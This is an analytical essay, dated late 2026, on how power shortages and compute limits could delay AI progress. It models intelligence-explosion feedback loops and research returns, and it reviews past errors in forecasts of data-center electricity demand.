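At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying a pretraining run by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the run can start with better methods.

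A delay that recurs with every model slows progress more than a single delay. Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For the 14-day wait, the figures are about two and four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. During each wait, researchers use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

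By the same logic, a data center that opens six weeks late may hardly matter if the developer can run its experiments elsewhere. A power shortage would matter far more if it delayed every new data center and held up experiments as well as training. Both estimates rely on the same model, though, and its recent forecast was too low, judging by METR's report. In August, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by November as much as the group now infers from the report.

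### Why some forecasts say "soon or much later"

Developers have increased their computing quickly by spending much more each year and using much more power. Neither spending nor power use can keep growing at this rate for long, so effective compute will probably grow by more orders of magnitude in the next few years than in the same number of years in the 2030s. Developers will reach a milestone before growth slows if it needs little more than today's computing, but if it needs much more, the last part of the increase will be slow.

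Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone needs between 1 and 100 million times the level of effective compute at the end of 2026, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. On the current trend, with algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year adds about 12 percentage points to the chance that the milestone has arrived, and the chance reaches 50 percent around the end of 2030.

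If power stops growing at that point, the median date stays the same, but the later dates in the forecast are pushed back. The chance reaches 75 percent at about the end of 2032 on trend, in early 2034 if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on computing, and in late 2037 if it slows in proportion to computing.

Scott Alexander's forecast has a similar shape. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25 percent chance that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Among his reasons for later dates is a worldwide shortage of computing around 2028, which would delay AI more if algorithmic progress depends more heavily on computing than he expects. He also allows for other obstacles and for being wrong altogether, so computing accounts for only part of the long tail.

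By November 2026, several forecasters had moved toward shorter timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace a company's whole research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simpler extrapolations put that AI's arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If they are right, a power shortage in the 2030s would come too late to affect either milestone.

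These forecasts are not independent, because METR's report was the largest single influence on them. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other forecasts that people revised after reading the report, and also notes many skeptics. The report covers one company over a short period. If the fast progress at Anthropic turns out to be temporary or limited to tasks that are easy to grade, much of the probability these forecasters put on 2027 should move to later years, and some of it would have to move past 2030, when the power supply matters.

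### Whether a delay would help safety work

People who worry about losing control of advanced AI usually want more time before it arrives. Gould and Bostock report that Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years, because he doubts that researchers are close to knowing how to make AI safe when it is far smarter than people. By either standard, the six-week delay from a doubled electricity price would help very little. Freezing power could add between one and five years.

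However, an energy shortage might come at the wrong time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause before the critical period is less useful, because safety work has less effect then, and that it may even leave less time later. One reason is that researchers learn most about dangerous AI from systems that resemble it. The essay argues for limits that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn more, and nobody can adjust a power shortage that way. If AI automates research in 2027, a shortage that starts to limit computing around 2030 will come too late to help.

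The end of a shortage could also be risky. Developers would have new algorithms and chips ready for whatever power became available, so progress might speed up suddenly. The jump would probably be smaller than after a legal pause, because power stations open one at a time.

The effect of a computing shortage depends largely on which country has it. The United States lacks power and China lacks chips, so an American shortage would mainly slow American developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not learn from American ones. It predicts that limits on computing or research methods would make the United States lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step in capability requires multiplying the amount of computing, so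 even a large cut causes a limited setback. Another is that Chinese developers have less to copy when American ones slow down.

That argument is stronger for a single cut than for a lasting shortage. A country whose computing grows 1.43-fold a year loses ground to one growing 3.28-fold by a factor of 2.3 each year. At those rates a tenfold advantage would disappear in under three years, provided China could get the chips. Governments might also react to the fear of falling behind long before it happened. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to slow down safely, and none had a clear answer.

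Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until their security and safety methods are ready. Christiano also worries that if a company builds very powerful AI and holds it back, someone may steal the system or the methods behind it. An energy shortage that prevents the company from training the system avoids part of this danger because there is no finished model to steal, though the methods could still leak.

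Delay also has drawbacks. Fist and Khan point out in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slower progress could postpone new medicines and other large benefits, though they still want the American government to prepare for a possible slowdown in case the risks turn out to be serious. Safety researchers also need computing for their experiments, and a company short of electricity might cut their share first.

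A shortage would probably help somewhat if it lasted several years, affected all the leading countries and came while the most dangerous systems were still some way off. It would help less than a deliberate slowdown of the same length, because companies that agree to slow down can also agree to improve security and test their models more thoroughly. Companies short of power are likely to put their best researchers to work on getting more computing out of each watt.

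## Whether an intelligence explosion could happen on a fixed power supply

The delays calculated so far assume that algorithms improve at a steady pace or slow down along with computing. If AI does the research, better software could instead speed up the search for still better software. Developers might then make up for a shortage of power without opening new power stations.

### Three feedback loops

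*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms, better training data and better ways of using finished models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that each chip does more. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more chip factories and mine the raw materials. More chips need more electricity, so this loop also requires building power stations.

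The table gives Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates and adds what each loop means for the power supply. A loop accelerates if, once AI does all the work, each advance takes less time than the one before.

| Loop | Extra power | Time per round | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | None | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
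| Chip technology | None, if new chips replace old ones | Many months | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Rises with the number of chips | Years | 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

The probabilities don't account for regulation, war and other human obstacles. The software loop can go faster than the table suggests, because developers can improve a finished model without training a new one. The chip technology loop is slower because factories have to adopt each new design and then make enough chips to matter. At recent growth rates, it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist.

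On these figures, software and chip technology account for 18 of the 23 orders of magnitude available on Earth, and neither needs more power. A fixed power supply would therefore rule out only the slowest part of the explosion. But the 18 orders are very uncertain. Today's kind of chip can improve only about a hundredfold, and the rest of the millionfold gain requires getting close to Landauer's limit. Software accounts for 12 orders. Five of them are the gap between the estimated 10²⁴ operations a person uses to learn over 30 years and the 10²⁹ that the first AI to match top experts might need. The other seven are a guess at how much better a machine could learn than a brain, and estimates of the brain's computing differ by a factor of tens of millions.

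The chip technology loop could still help a developer that is short of power. Computing per watt at the largest sites has been growing about 1.43-fold a year. If AI compressed two years of that progress into one, growth would be 1.43², or about 2-fold a year, and the computing available from a fixed power supply would double about every year instead of every two years.

### When the software loop speeds up

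Whether the software loop speeds up or slows down depends on a number called r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort counts all the work so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much as 100 people. If S is software quality and E is cumulative effort, the definition gives

S ∝ E^r, and therefore E ∝ S^(1/r)

The growth rate of S is r times the growth rate of E. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so the effort added each year is proportional to S. Then

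growth rate of S = r × (effort per year / E) ∝ S / S^(1/r) = S^(1 − 1/r)

As software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. In the second case, good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is about 11 percent less time at r = 1.2 and about 19 percent more at r = 0.8.

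Suppose the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings, which improve the software about a thousandfold, would then take 6.3 months at r = 1.2 and about 25 months at r = 0.8. At r = 1.2 the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within about nine months, but real software would reach some limit first.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a weaker version of this rule. They multiply the exponent by a factor p, with a median of 0.3, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and because progress also depends on experiments. Each doubling is then only about 3 percent shorter than the one before at r = 1.2, and about 5 percent longer at r = 0.8, so ten doublings take 8.6 and 12.8 months respectively.

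With changes that small, the starting speed matters more than r for the first thousandfold gain. Davidson and Houlden consider a company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They estimate that its software would at first improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. They put the recent doubling time at three months, so at the median speed-up it would start at about 11 days. The ten doublings needed for a thousandfold gain would then take a little over three months at r = 1.2 and not quite five at r = 0.8. If software at first improved only twice as fast as in recent years, they would take 13 and 19 months respectively.

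Their full model also lowers r as software approaches its limits. With computing held fixed, it gives about a 60 percent chance that AI makes more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, within a single year, and about a 20 percent chance that it makes more than ten.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a new estimate and collects the older ones, including two from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

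| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Image recognition, with adjustments (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill found that their estimate of returns drops by about a factor of three, to below 1, when they account for limits on computing. They think the existing data are too weak to settle the question and call for experiments.

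Some of these numbers depend heavily on judgment. Davidson and Houlden started from 1.4, an estimate for training image-recognition models. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it to 4 to include improvements that come after the main training run. Then they cut it to 3 because the computing power available for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because some past gains came from methods suited to ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because the easiest improvements will be gone. Without the doubling, the same steps end at about 0.6.

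Tadepalli argues that an explosion needs returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency, which a single r doesn't show. If AI needs less computing to run but can't learn to do more of the research, the tasks left to people limit progress. If it can do more of the research but needs just as much computing, a fixed stock of chips never supports more AI researchers. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, so the explosion depends mostly on how quickly the computing, and hence the electricity, needed for each AI researcher falls.

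In simulations that drew inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and the model leaves out experiments. The result depended heavily on how fast efficiency improved. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

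One piece of evidence suggests that r is far lower when computing is fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gain from algorithms came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Tadepalli estimates that only about 2.6-fold of the total 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 did not depend on scale. If only that part continued, r would be about 0.1, and in the simple model each doubling would take hundreds of times as long as the last.

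Past research probably understates how much progress is possible with a fixed amount of computing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found methods for large training runs because they expected to have them. People or AI systems limited to a fixed amount of computing would look for methods that suit it, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested how much they would find.

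Cunningham and colleagues also check whether the loop is strong enough today to sustain itself. They assume r is 1 and estimate that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity over that period, which is probably too high, but even that comes to only 9 percent per point. In September 2026 the loop still seemed too weak to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger.

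### Whether experiments would run short of computing

On a fixed power supply, AI researchers would have to share a limited amount of computing with the experiments they run. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research computing used by its coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer with plenty of power can expand both uses, but one with a fixed supply has to take chips from experiments to run more AI researchers.

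How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, written σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a developer that keeps its costs down uses σ percent more computing per researcher. When σ is above 1, enough additional researchers can make up for any shortage of computing. When it is below 1, the two inputs need each other, and research can't go beyond a certain speed however many researchers there are. If both inputs start out equally important, that top speed is

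2^(σ / (1 − σ)) times the present speed

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the results for several values, here converted to σ.

| σ | Top speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. That implies a top speed of five or six times today's. Epoch AI concluded that at such a value a software explosion would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

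For AI research itself, Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting models give σ values of 2.58 and −0.10. The first is high because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and AI companies used so much more of it that its share of their costs rose. The second is low because experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs became more expensive relative to wages, and companies kept paying for them. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

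Both estimates rest on 27 observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A later estimate that OpenAI spent 90 percent of its 2024 research computing on experiments implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as training. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, σ would not change. But the ratio may well have shifted over the decade, and the second estimate of σ in particular depends on it.

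Forethought gives several reasons to expect computing to be less of a bottleneck in AI research than capital is in manufacturing. Better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Economists usually estimate σ from changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labor to capital, while automation could multiply the amount of research labor by thousands. Those studies also cover additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. When eight AI researchers were asked how fast AI progress would be if a company's whole staff were as good as its best employee, their median guess was six times as fast. Finally, σ tends to be higher over long periods, when companies can reorganize their work around whatever is plentiful, and AI might do that reorganizing in weeks.

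A skeptic can answer that researchers need tests close to the size of the largest models. Forethought replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing, so the world could run fewer such tests, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument that full-scale tests are not necessary. It is weaker support for the claim that algorithms would keep improving on a fixed supply of computing, since the total supply grew enormously over the same ten years.

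Cunningham and colleagues describe a July 2026 METR test that is more discouraging for the software loop. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors achieve a 1 percent speed-up for roughly $2,500 worth of work. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars of computing. More such agents would mostly search for improvements that others had already found. Better agents might not have this problem.

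Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two necessary steps each take half of the computing for a training run. If AI cuts the computing for one step to almost nothing but can't improve the other, the run still needs at least half as much computing as before. Progress would look like an intelligence explosion for a while and then stop.

Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. The METR test and the gains that depended on scale both suggest that the chance is in the lower half of that range. A thousandfold gain is considerably more likely, since it could happen before a shortage of experiments has much effect. Forethought calculates that if σ is at least 0.83, the shortage hardly matters until research labor has grown by several orders of magnitude.

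### Energy and industry as a brake

Some critics doubt that software alone can improve AI very much. The philosopher Magnus Vinding has long argued that humanity's ability to improve its technology belongs to the whole economy, with its tools, factories, energy supply and millions of specialists, rather than to any single mind. On this view, an AI can't advance far ahead of the industry that supports it, because faster progress needs better machines, which need more materials and energy, and all of these grow slowly. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two researchers who have written for Epoch AI, doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten.

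Vinding's argument is convincing for the economy as a whole, because better AI software does not by itself build a transmission line or finish a clinical trial. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between the narrow abilities that improve algorithms and the broad ones that raise economic output. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate without similar progress in the broad ones, most likely in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics.

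But software could still improve greatly before slow industrial growth limits it. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows down, with chip technology and industry driving later progress, slowly at first. They equate a thousandfold gain in effective compute with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By the earlier calculation, the ten doublings of software needed for such a gain might take three to eighteen months, while a new American power plant waits about five years for its grid connection. A power shortage would not prevent this jump if it needed no new power, but could keep software from improving further.

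Such a jump would also change how much power the rest of the economy needs for AI. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI matches a human expert when it uses as much computing as the brain, which they put at 10¹⁵ operations per second. One H100 provides about that much computing, which would take roughly 630 watts at the efficiency of the Colossus 2 data center. AI data centers worldwide probably have 57 GW at the end of 2026, enough to run about 90 million such AI workers if they did nothing else. Matching the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers one for one would take 2,200 GW, about two-thirds of today's electricity supply.

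A 40-fold gain in software efficiency would remove that difference without any new power. The calculation depends on a hugely uncertain estimate of how much computing the brain does, and AI workers that never sleep would need less power for the same output. Even so, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would make energy much less of a constraint on the economic transformation.

### How fast industry and energy could grow

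If progress from the software loop slows, an explosion could still come from industry. Robots that can build everything needed to make more robots can double their number repeatedly, as long as materials and energy last. Davidson and colleagues think this loop is the most likely of the three to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as much, and better robots can build even more. In the past, innovation has more than made up for scarcer raw materials. In their "gradual" scenario, the industrial loop starts no faster than AI progress between 2020 and 2024, and doubling times shrink to months only later.

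Energy limits how fast this loop can run. One way to estimate the limit is to use the energy payback time of solar panels, the 0.7 to 3.1 years that a panel needs to produce as much energy as it took to make. If all the output of existing panels went into making new ones, solar capacity would double in

payback time × ln 2

or between about six months and two years. The table compares this with recent growth. Its last column shows how long a 100,000-fold expansion, which takes almost 17 doublings, would last at each rate.

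| Basis | Doubling time | Time for 100,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| World solar output in 2025 | 2.7 years | 44 years |
| Power of AI data centers in 2026 | 1.1 years | 18 years |
| Solar panels making solar panels, payback of 3.1 years | 2.1 years | 36 years |
| Solar panels making solar panels, payback of 0.7 years | 0.5 years | 8 years |

AI data centers can grow as fast as they do now only because they use a small share of an existing power supply. Once they use most of it, they can't grow faster than energy production. The solar figures don't include the time it takes to build factories, batteries and power lines, so the real doubling time would be longer unless robots could build these very quickly.

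Davidson and colleagues mention a much faster possibility, in which computing hardware multiplies within days. Physics does not forbid this, since fruit flies can double their number in about a day and each new fly has a brain. But flies need plenty of food that something else has grown. Machines that run on sunlight would have to make their own energy collectors, and today's solar panels take too much energy to make for such machines to double in days. Panels that took a hundredth as much energy to make could allow it. Doubling this fast on sunlight is physically possible, since duckweed, a floating plant, does it every two or three days, but no known technology comes close.

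Sunlight also limits how far the power supply could grow on Earth. About 170,000 TW strikes the planet, and panels that converted a fifth of it would supply 34,000 TW. A 100,000-fold expansion from 57 GW would require 5,700 TW, so the panels would have to capture about a sixth of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Davidson and colleagues' 100,000-fold figure is therefore near the upper end of what people could plausibly build. Collecting the sun's entire output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude, because only about one part in two billion of it strikes the Earth.

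The ceiling hardly affects a forecast for the 2030s. Even at the fastest rate in the table, an industrial loop that began in 2035 would not reach the ceiling until 2043. The forecast depends much more on when robots can build factories and power stations with little human help, and on where they are allowed to. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to start in the United States, where most AI chips are, but think an industrial one could favor China and the Gulf states, which build quickly and have fewer legal obstacles. American developers who use up the gains from software before their power supply has grown could then lose their lead.

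## Checking a forecast against earlier mistakes

Since at least the 1990s, people have forecast how much electricity computing will need, and the target dates of some of those forecasts have passed. The best-known ones were far too high, but several made shortly before the AI boom were too low. A forecaster therefore can't correct for past errors by halving every new number.

The faster power use grows, the less such an error shifts an AI forecast. At the largest AI sites, power use doubles every ten months, so a forecaster who overestimates their power needs by a factor of eight will predict that developers reach a given power limit two and a half years too early. If power use grew 17 percent a year, the same error would shift the date by 13 years.

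### The internet and half the grid

Peter Huber and Mark Mills made an error of about that size in Forbes in May 1999, when they wrote that the digital economy could use half of American electricity within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article with the first replies. Huber and Mills multiplied 100 million internet devices by hundreds to thousands of kWh each and got 290 TWh a year, or 8 percent of American electricity. Other computers and the factories that made them brought the total to 13 percent. Huber and Mills gave no calculation for the step from 13 percent to half, though they mentioned that web traffic was doubling every three months.

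The starting figure was already wrong. Huber and Mills assumed that a PC and its peripherals drew 1,000 watts, but a PC and monitor drew 150 to 200. Koomey (2000) reported in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* that measured data lowered the estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. All office, telephone and network equipment, including its manufacture, accounted for about 3 percent of American electricity use. National statistics also suggested that the original estimate was too high, since growth in electricity sales had slowed from 2.6 to 2.1 percent a year after 1995, just as internet use took off.

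By 2010 data centers used about 2 percent of American electricity, according to NASEO, the association of state energy officials. That figure leaves out PCs and chip factories, which the forecast included. But in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, Koomey (2026) estimates that all computing used only about 6 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, 15 years after the forecast's target date.

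Huber and Mills knew that chips were becoming more efficient, which is the main reason their forecast was wrong, but they expected demand to grow much faster. Their article compares a 1999 chip that ran 21 million transistors at 400 megahertz on 90 watts to one expected a decade later that would run 1.4 billion transistors at 1,800 megahertz on 175 watts. Multiplying transistors by speed gives a 300-fold increase for about twice the power.

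Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, recalls that top officials believed such claims and that companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants. It is hard to say how many of those plants were built even partly because of the internet forecast.

### Two warnings from 2015

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Rebooting the IT Revolution* (2015) warned that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produces. The calculation extrapolates how many instructions the world's computers can carry out, converts those instructions into bit switches, and multiplies by 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, roughly what the best systems of 2015 needed. Power Magazine puts projected energy production in 2040 at 8.6 × 10²⁰ joules.

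This calculation assumes that efficiency stays constant for 25 years. The same report estimates that practical systems could eventually need only 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit. At that level, the computing projected to exhaust the world's energy would use about 240 TWh a year, less than data centers use now. The association was asking for research money, and its calculation fairly illustrates what would happen without better chips, but it is not much use as a forecast. Computing's energy use in 2024 was less than 1 percent of the 2040 ceiling and would have to grow by about 36 percent a year to reach it on time.

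Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, did allow for efficiency. Their formula for data centers was

electricity = data traffic × electricity per unit of traffic

Andrae and Edler assumed that electricity per unit of traffic would fall by 15 percent a year in the best case, 10 percent in the expected case and 5 percent in the worst, with the first two rates slowing to 5 percent from 2022. These assumptions gave about 1,100, 3,000 and 8,000 TWh for 2030. The worst case would have been 13 percent of the world's electricity, though they thought economics would probably prevent it.

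In *Data Centre Energy Use*, Kamiya and Coroamă (2025) reviewed more than 100 studies and estimated that data centers actually used 300 to 380 TWh in 2023. By 2020 Andrae had cut his expected figure for 2030 to 974 TWh. The lower figure may be nearly right, since the IEA now projects 950 TWh, but much of the growth comes from AI, which a traffic formula doesn't capture. The older numbers kept circulating. The Shift Project, a French think tank, used them to estimate the climate effect of video streaming, confused bytes with bits, and overstated the effect about a hundredfold.

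### Why electricity use barely rose in the 2010s

The best evidence against the traffic method is *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020). Koomey, a co-author, summarizes the main results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). Between 2010 and 2018 the number of programs and virtual machines running in data centers rose 6.5-fold, traffic 11-fold and storage capacity 26-fold. Electricity use rose only 6 percent, from 194 to 205 TWh.

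On these figures, electricity per unit of traffic fell by about 25 percent a year, much faster than in Andrae and Edler's best case. Servers used a quarter as much energy to do the same computing, and each task needed a fifth as many servers because operators kept them busier. Cooling and other overheads also shrank.

Part of this gain could happen only once. Data Center Knowledge reports that small traditional data centers hosted 79 percent of the work in 2010, while cloud data centers hosted 89 percent in 2018. Mytton argues that AI developers can't repeat the saving from that move because they start out in large, efficient data centers. Masanet and colleagues claimed only that further efficiency gains could keep electricity use roughly flat through one more doubling of computing work. At the pace of the 2010s, that doubling would take about three years, so their claim extended to about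 2021.

### Forecasts that were too low

In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016) predicted that the electricity demand of American data centers would stay flat. It did for a while, and was 76 TWh in 2018. But by 2023 it had reached 176 TWh, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which many of the same researchers wrote. That is growth of 18 percent a year. Their scenarios for 2028 now go as high as 580 TWh.

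Power companies were similarly surprised, though they had less reason to specialize in data centers. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *America's Electricity Grids* (2026) describes more than two decades of near-flat American demand, during which policy focused on restraining consumption. Recent forecasts show national consumption rising 15 percent by 2030. In the 1970s, utilities made the opposite mistake and kept building for growth that was already slowing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls the failure to take in new information "assumption drag", and the term fits both episodes.

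Underestimates have continued into the AI boom. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of American electricity by 2030, a range 60 percent above EPRI's earlier scenarios. Lovins, who had been right about the internet, argued in May 2025 that AI's effect on electricity demand was barely distinguishable from normal fluctuations. According to the IEA, AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and data centers overall used 17 percent more. Lovins may still be right that many utilities are planning for customers they will never have.

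### Scoring the August 2024 projections

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much power and how many chips AI developers could obtain by 2030. These were estimates of what was feasible, and 2030 is still four years away, but some can already be compared with newer figures. The chip figures in the table are worldwide, and the rest are for the United States.

| Quantity | Projection for 2030 | Latest figure |
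|---|---|---|
| Largest single site | 1 to 5 GW | about 1.04 GW of computing hardware (November 2026) |
| All data centers | about 90 GW | more than 50 GW (February 2026) |
| AI data centers | about 30 GW | about 28 GW (end of 2026) |
| Chips for one training run | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | about 39 million for all uses (late 2026) |
| Power for the largest training run | about 6 GW | 0.10 to 0.15 GW (early 2025) |

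Epoch AI's clearest error was its forecast for AI data centers, which was too low. It started from 3 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2023 and assumed that total data center capacity would grow 15 percent a year, a rate based largely on forecasts by utilities, banks and EPRI. After subtracting other uses, it projected 30 GW for AI in 2030, which implied growth of 47 percent a year. AI capacity instead seems to have grown about 2.1-fold a year and has nearly reached the 2030 figure already. Epoch AI had warned that its method was arguably conservative.

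The 28 GW figure is a rough estimate, but satellite tracking by the IEA provides some independent support. It shows that the capacity of data centers built for AI more than tripled in 18 months, which is also growth of at least 2.1-fold a year.

The figure of more than 50 GW for all data centers comes from *Grid Impacts of High Load Factor Load* (2026), a memo from the data center company CloudHQ. Growing 15 percent a year from Epoch AI's figure of 40 GW in 2024 gives about 49 GW in February 2026, so the projection was on track then. It probably no longer is, because AI capacity has kept growing much faster.

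The chip projection looks sound. Epoch AI counted about 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025, and 2.6-fold growth would bring the total to 39 million a year later. If the total then grows until 2030 at the computing rates of the low, middle and high paths, and one training run gets a quarter of it, that run would have roughly 65 million, 130 million or 270 million H100-equivalents, all within the projected range.

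The projection for the largest run can't be checked yet. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips, lower precision and longer runs to cut the power needed for a given amount of computing by a factor of 24. Longer runs accounted for a factor of three, which now looks doubtful. That is one reason Epoch AI's later forecast with EPRI was higher. Epoch AI also expected power to run short before chips. By 2026, grid connections and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need were both scarce, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least through 2027.

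Epoch AI's short-range forecasts have done better. In November 2025 the group used satellite images and permits to predict that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. A year later its estimate was 1.5 million.

### Recurring mistakes and how to spot them

The largest overestimates come from holding efficiency constant, or nearly so. A forecast probably does this if it multiplies a growing number of devices, bits or queries by a fixed amount of energy for each. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, so last year's figure for a text query is useless for 2030. But agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per task as simple text, so applying the falling energy use of a text query to all of AI leads to an underestimate.

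A forecaster also needs to know what causes a growth rate and whether that cause will last. If web traffic had kept doubling every three months, it would have grown a trillionfold in ten years. Flat demand in the 2010s likewise depended on the move to cloud data centers. A forecaster should be suspicious of any unexplained rate, especially if it is projected more than five years ahead, the limit that Kamiya and Coroamă recommend. The forecaster can fix this by splitting the growth into its sources, as Moore did in 1975.

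Announced projects are easy to mistake for future demand, so a forecast that adds up requests for power should say what share of them it expects to be built. By February 2025 the Texas grid operator had requests for 99 GW of new load, more than double the amount a year earlier and above its record peak demand of 85.5 GW. Levy (2025) reported that lawmakers and regulators were asking whether utilities' forecasts could be trusted. The IEA found that only about a fifth of American projects to power data centers with on-site gas had begun clearing land or building.

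Rated capacity is the most power a site can draw, and average use is usually much lower. Epoch AI's 2024 sources put average use at 40 to 60 percent of capacity for data centers in general. Multiplying rated capacity by all 8,760 hours in a year therefore usually overstates energy use. For 50 GW, it gives 438 TWh, compared with 219 TWh at half load. The estimate that AI data centers worldwide now use around 350 TWh a year assumes average use of 70 percent of capacity; at 50 percent, it would be 250 TWh. Rated capacity still matters for forecasting the timing of AI progress, because a grid connection has to cover peak demand.

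Overheads cause similar confusion between a site's total power and the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI finds that the total is typically about 1.3 times the equipment's power, so the largest site in the table needs about 1.35 GW in all.

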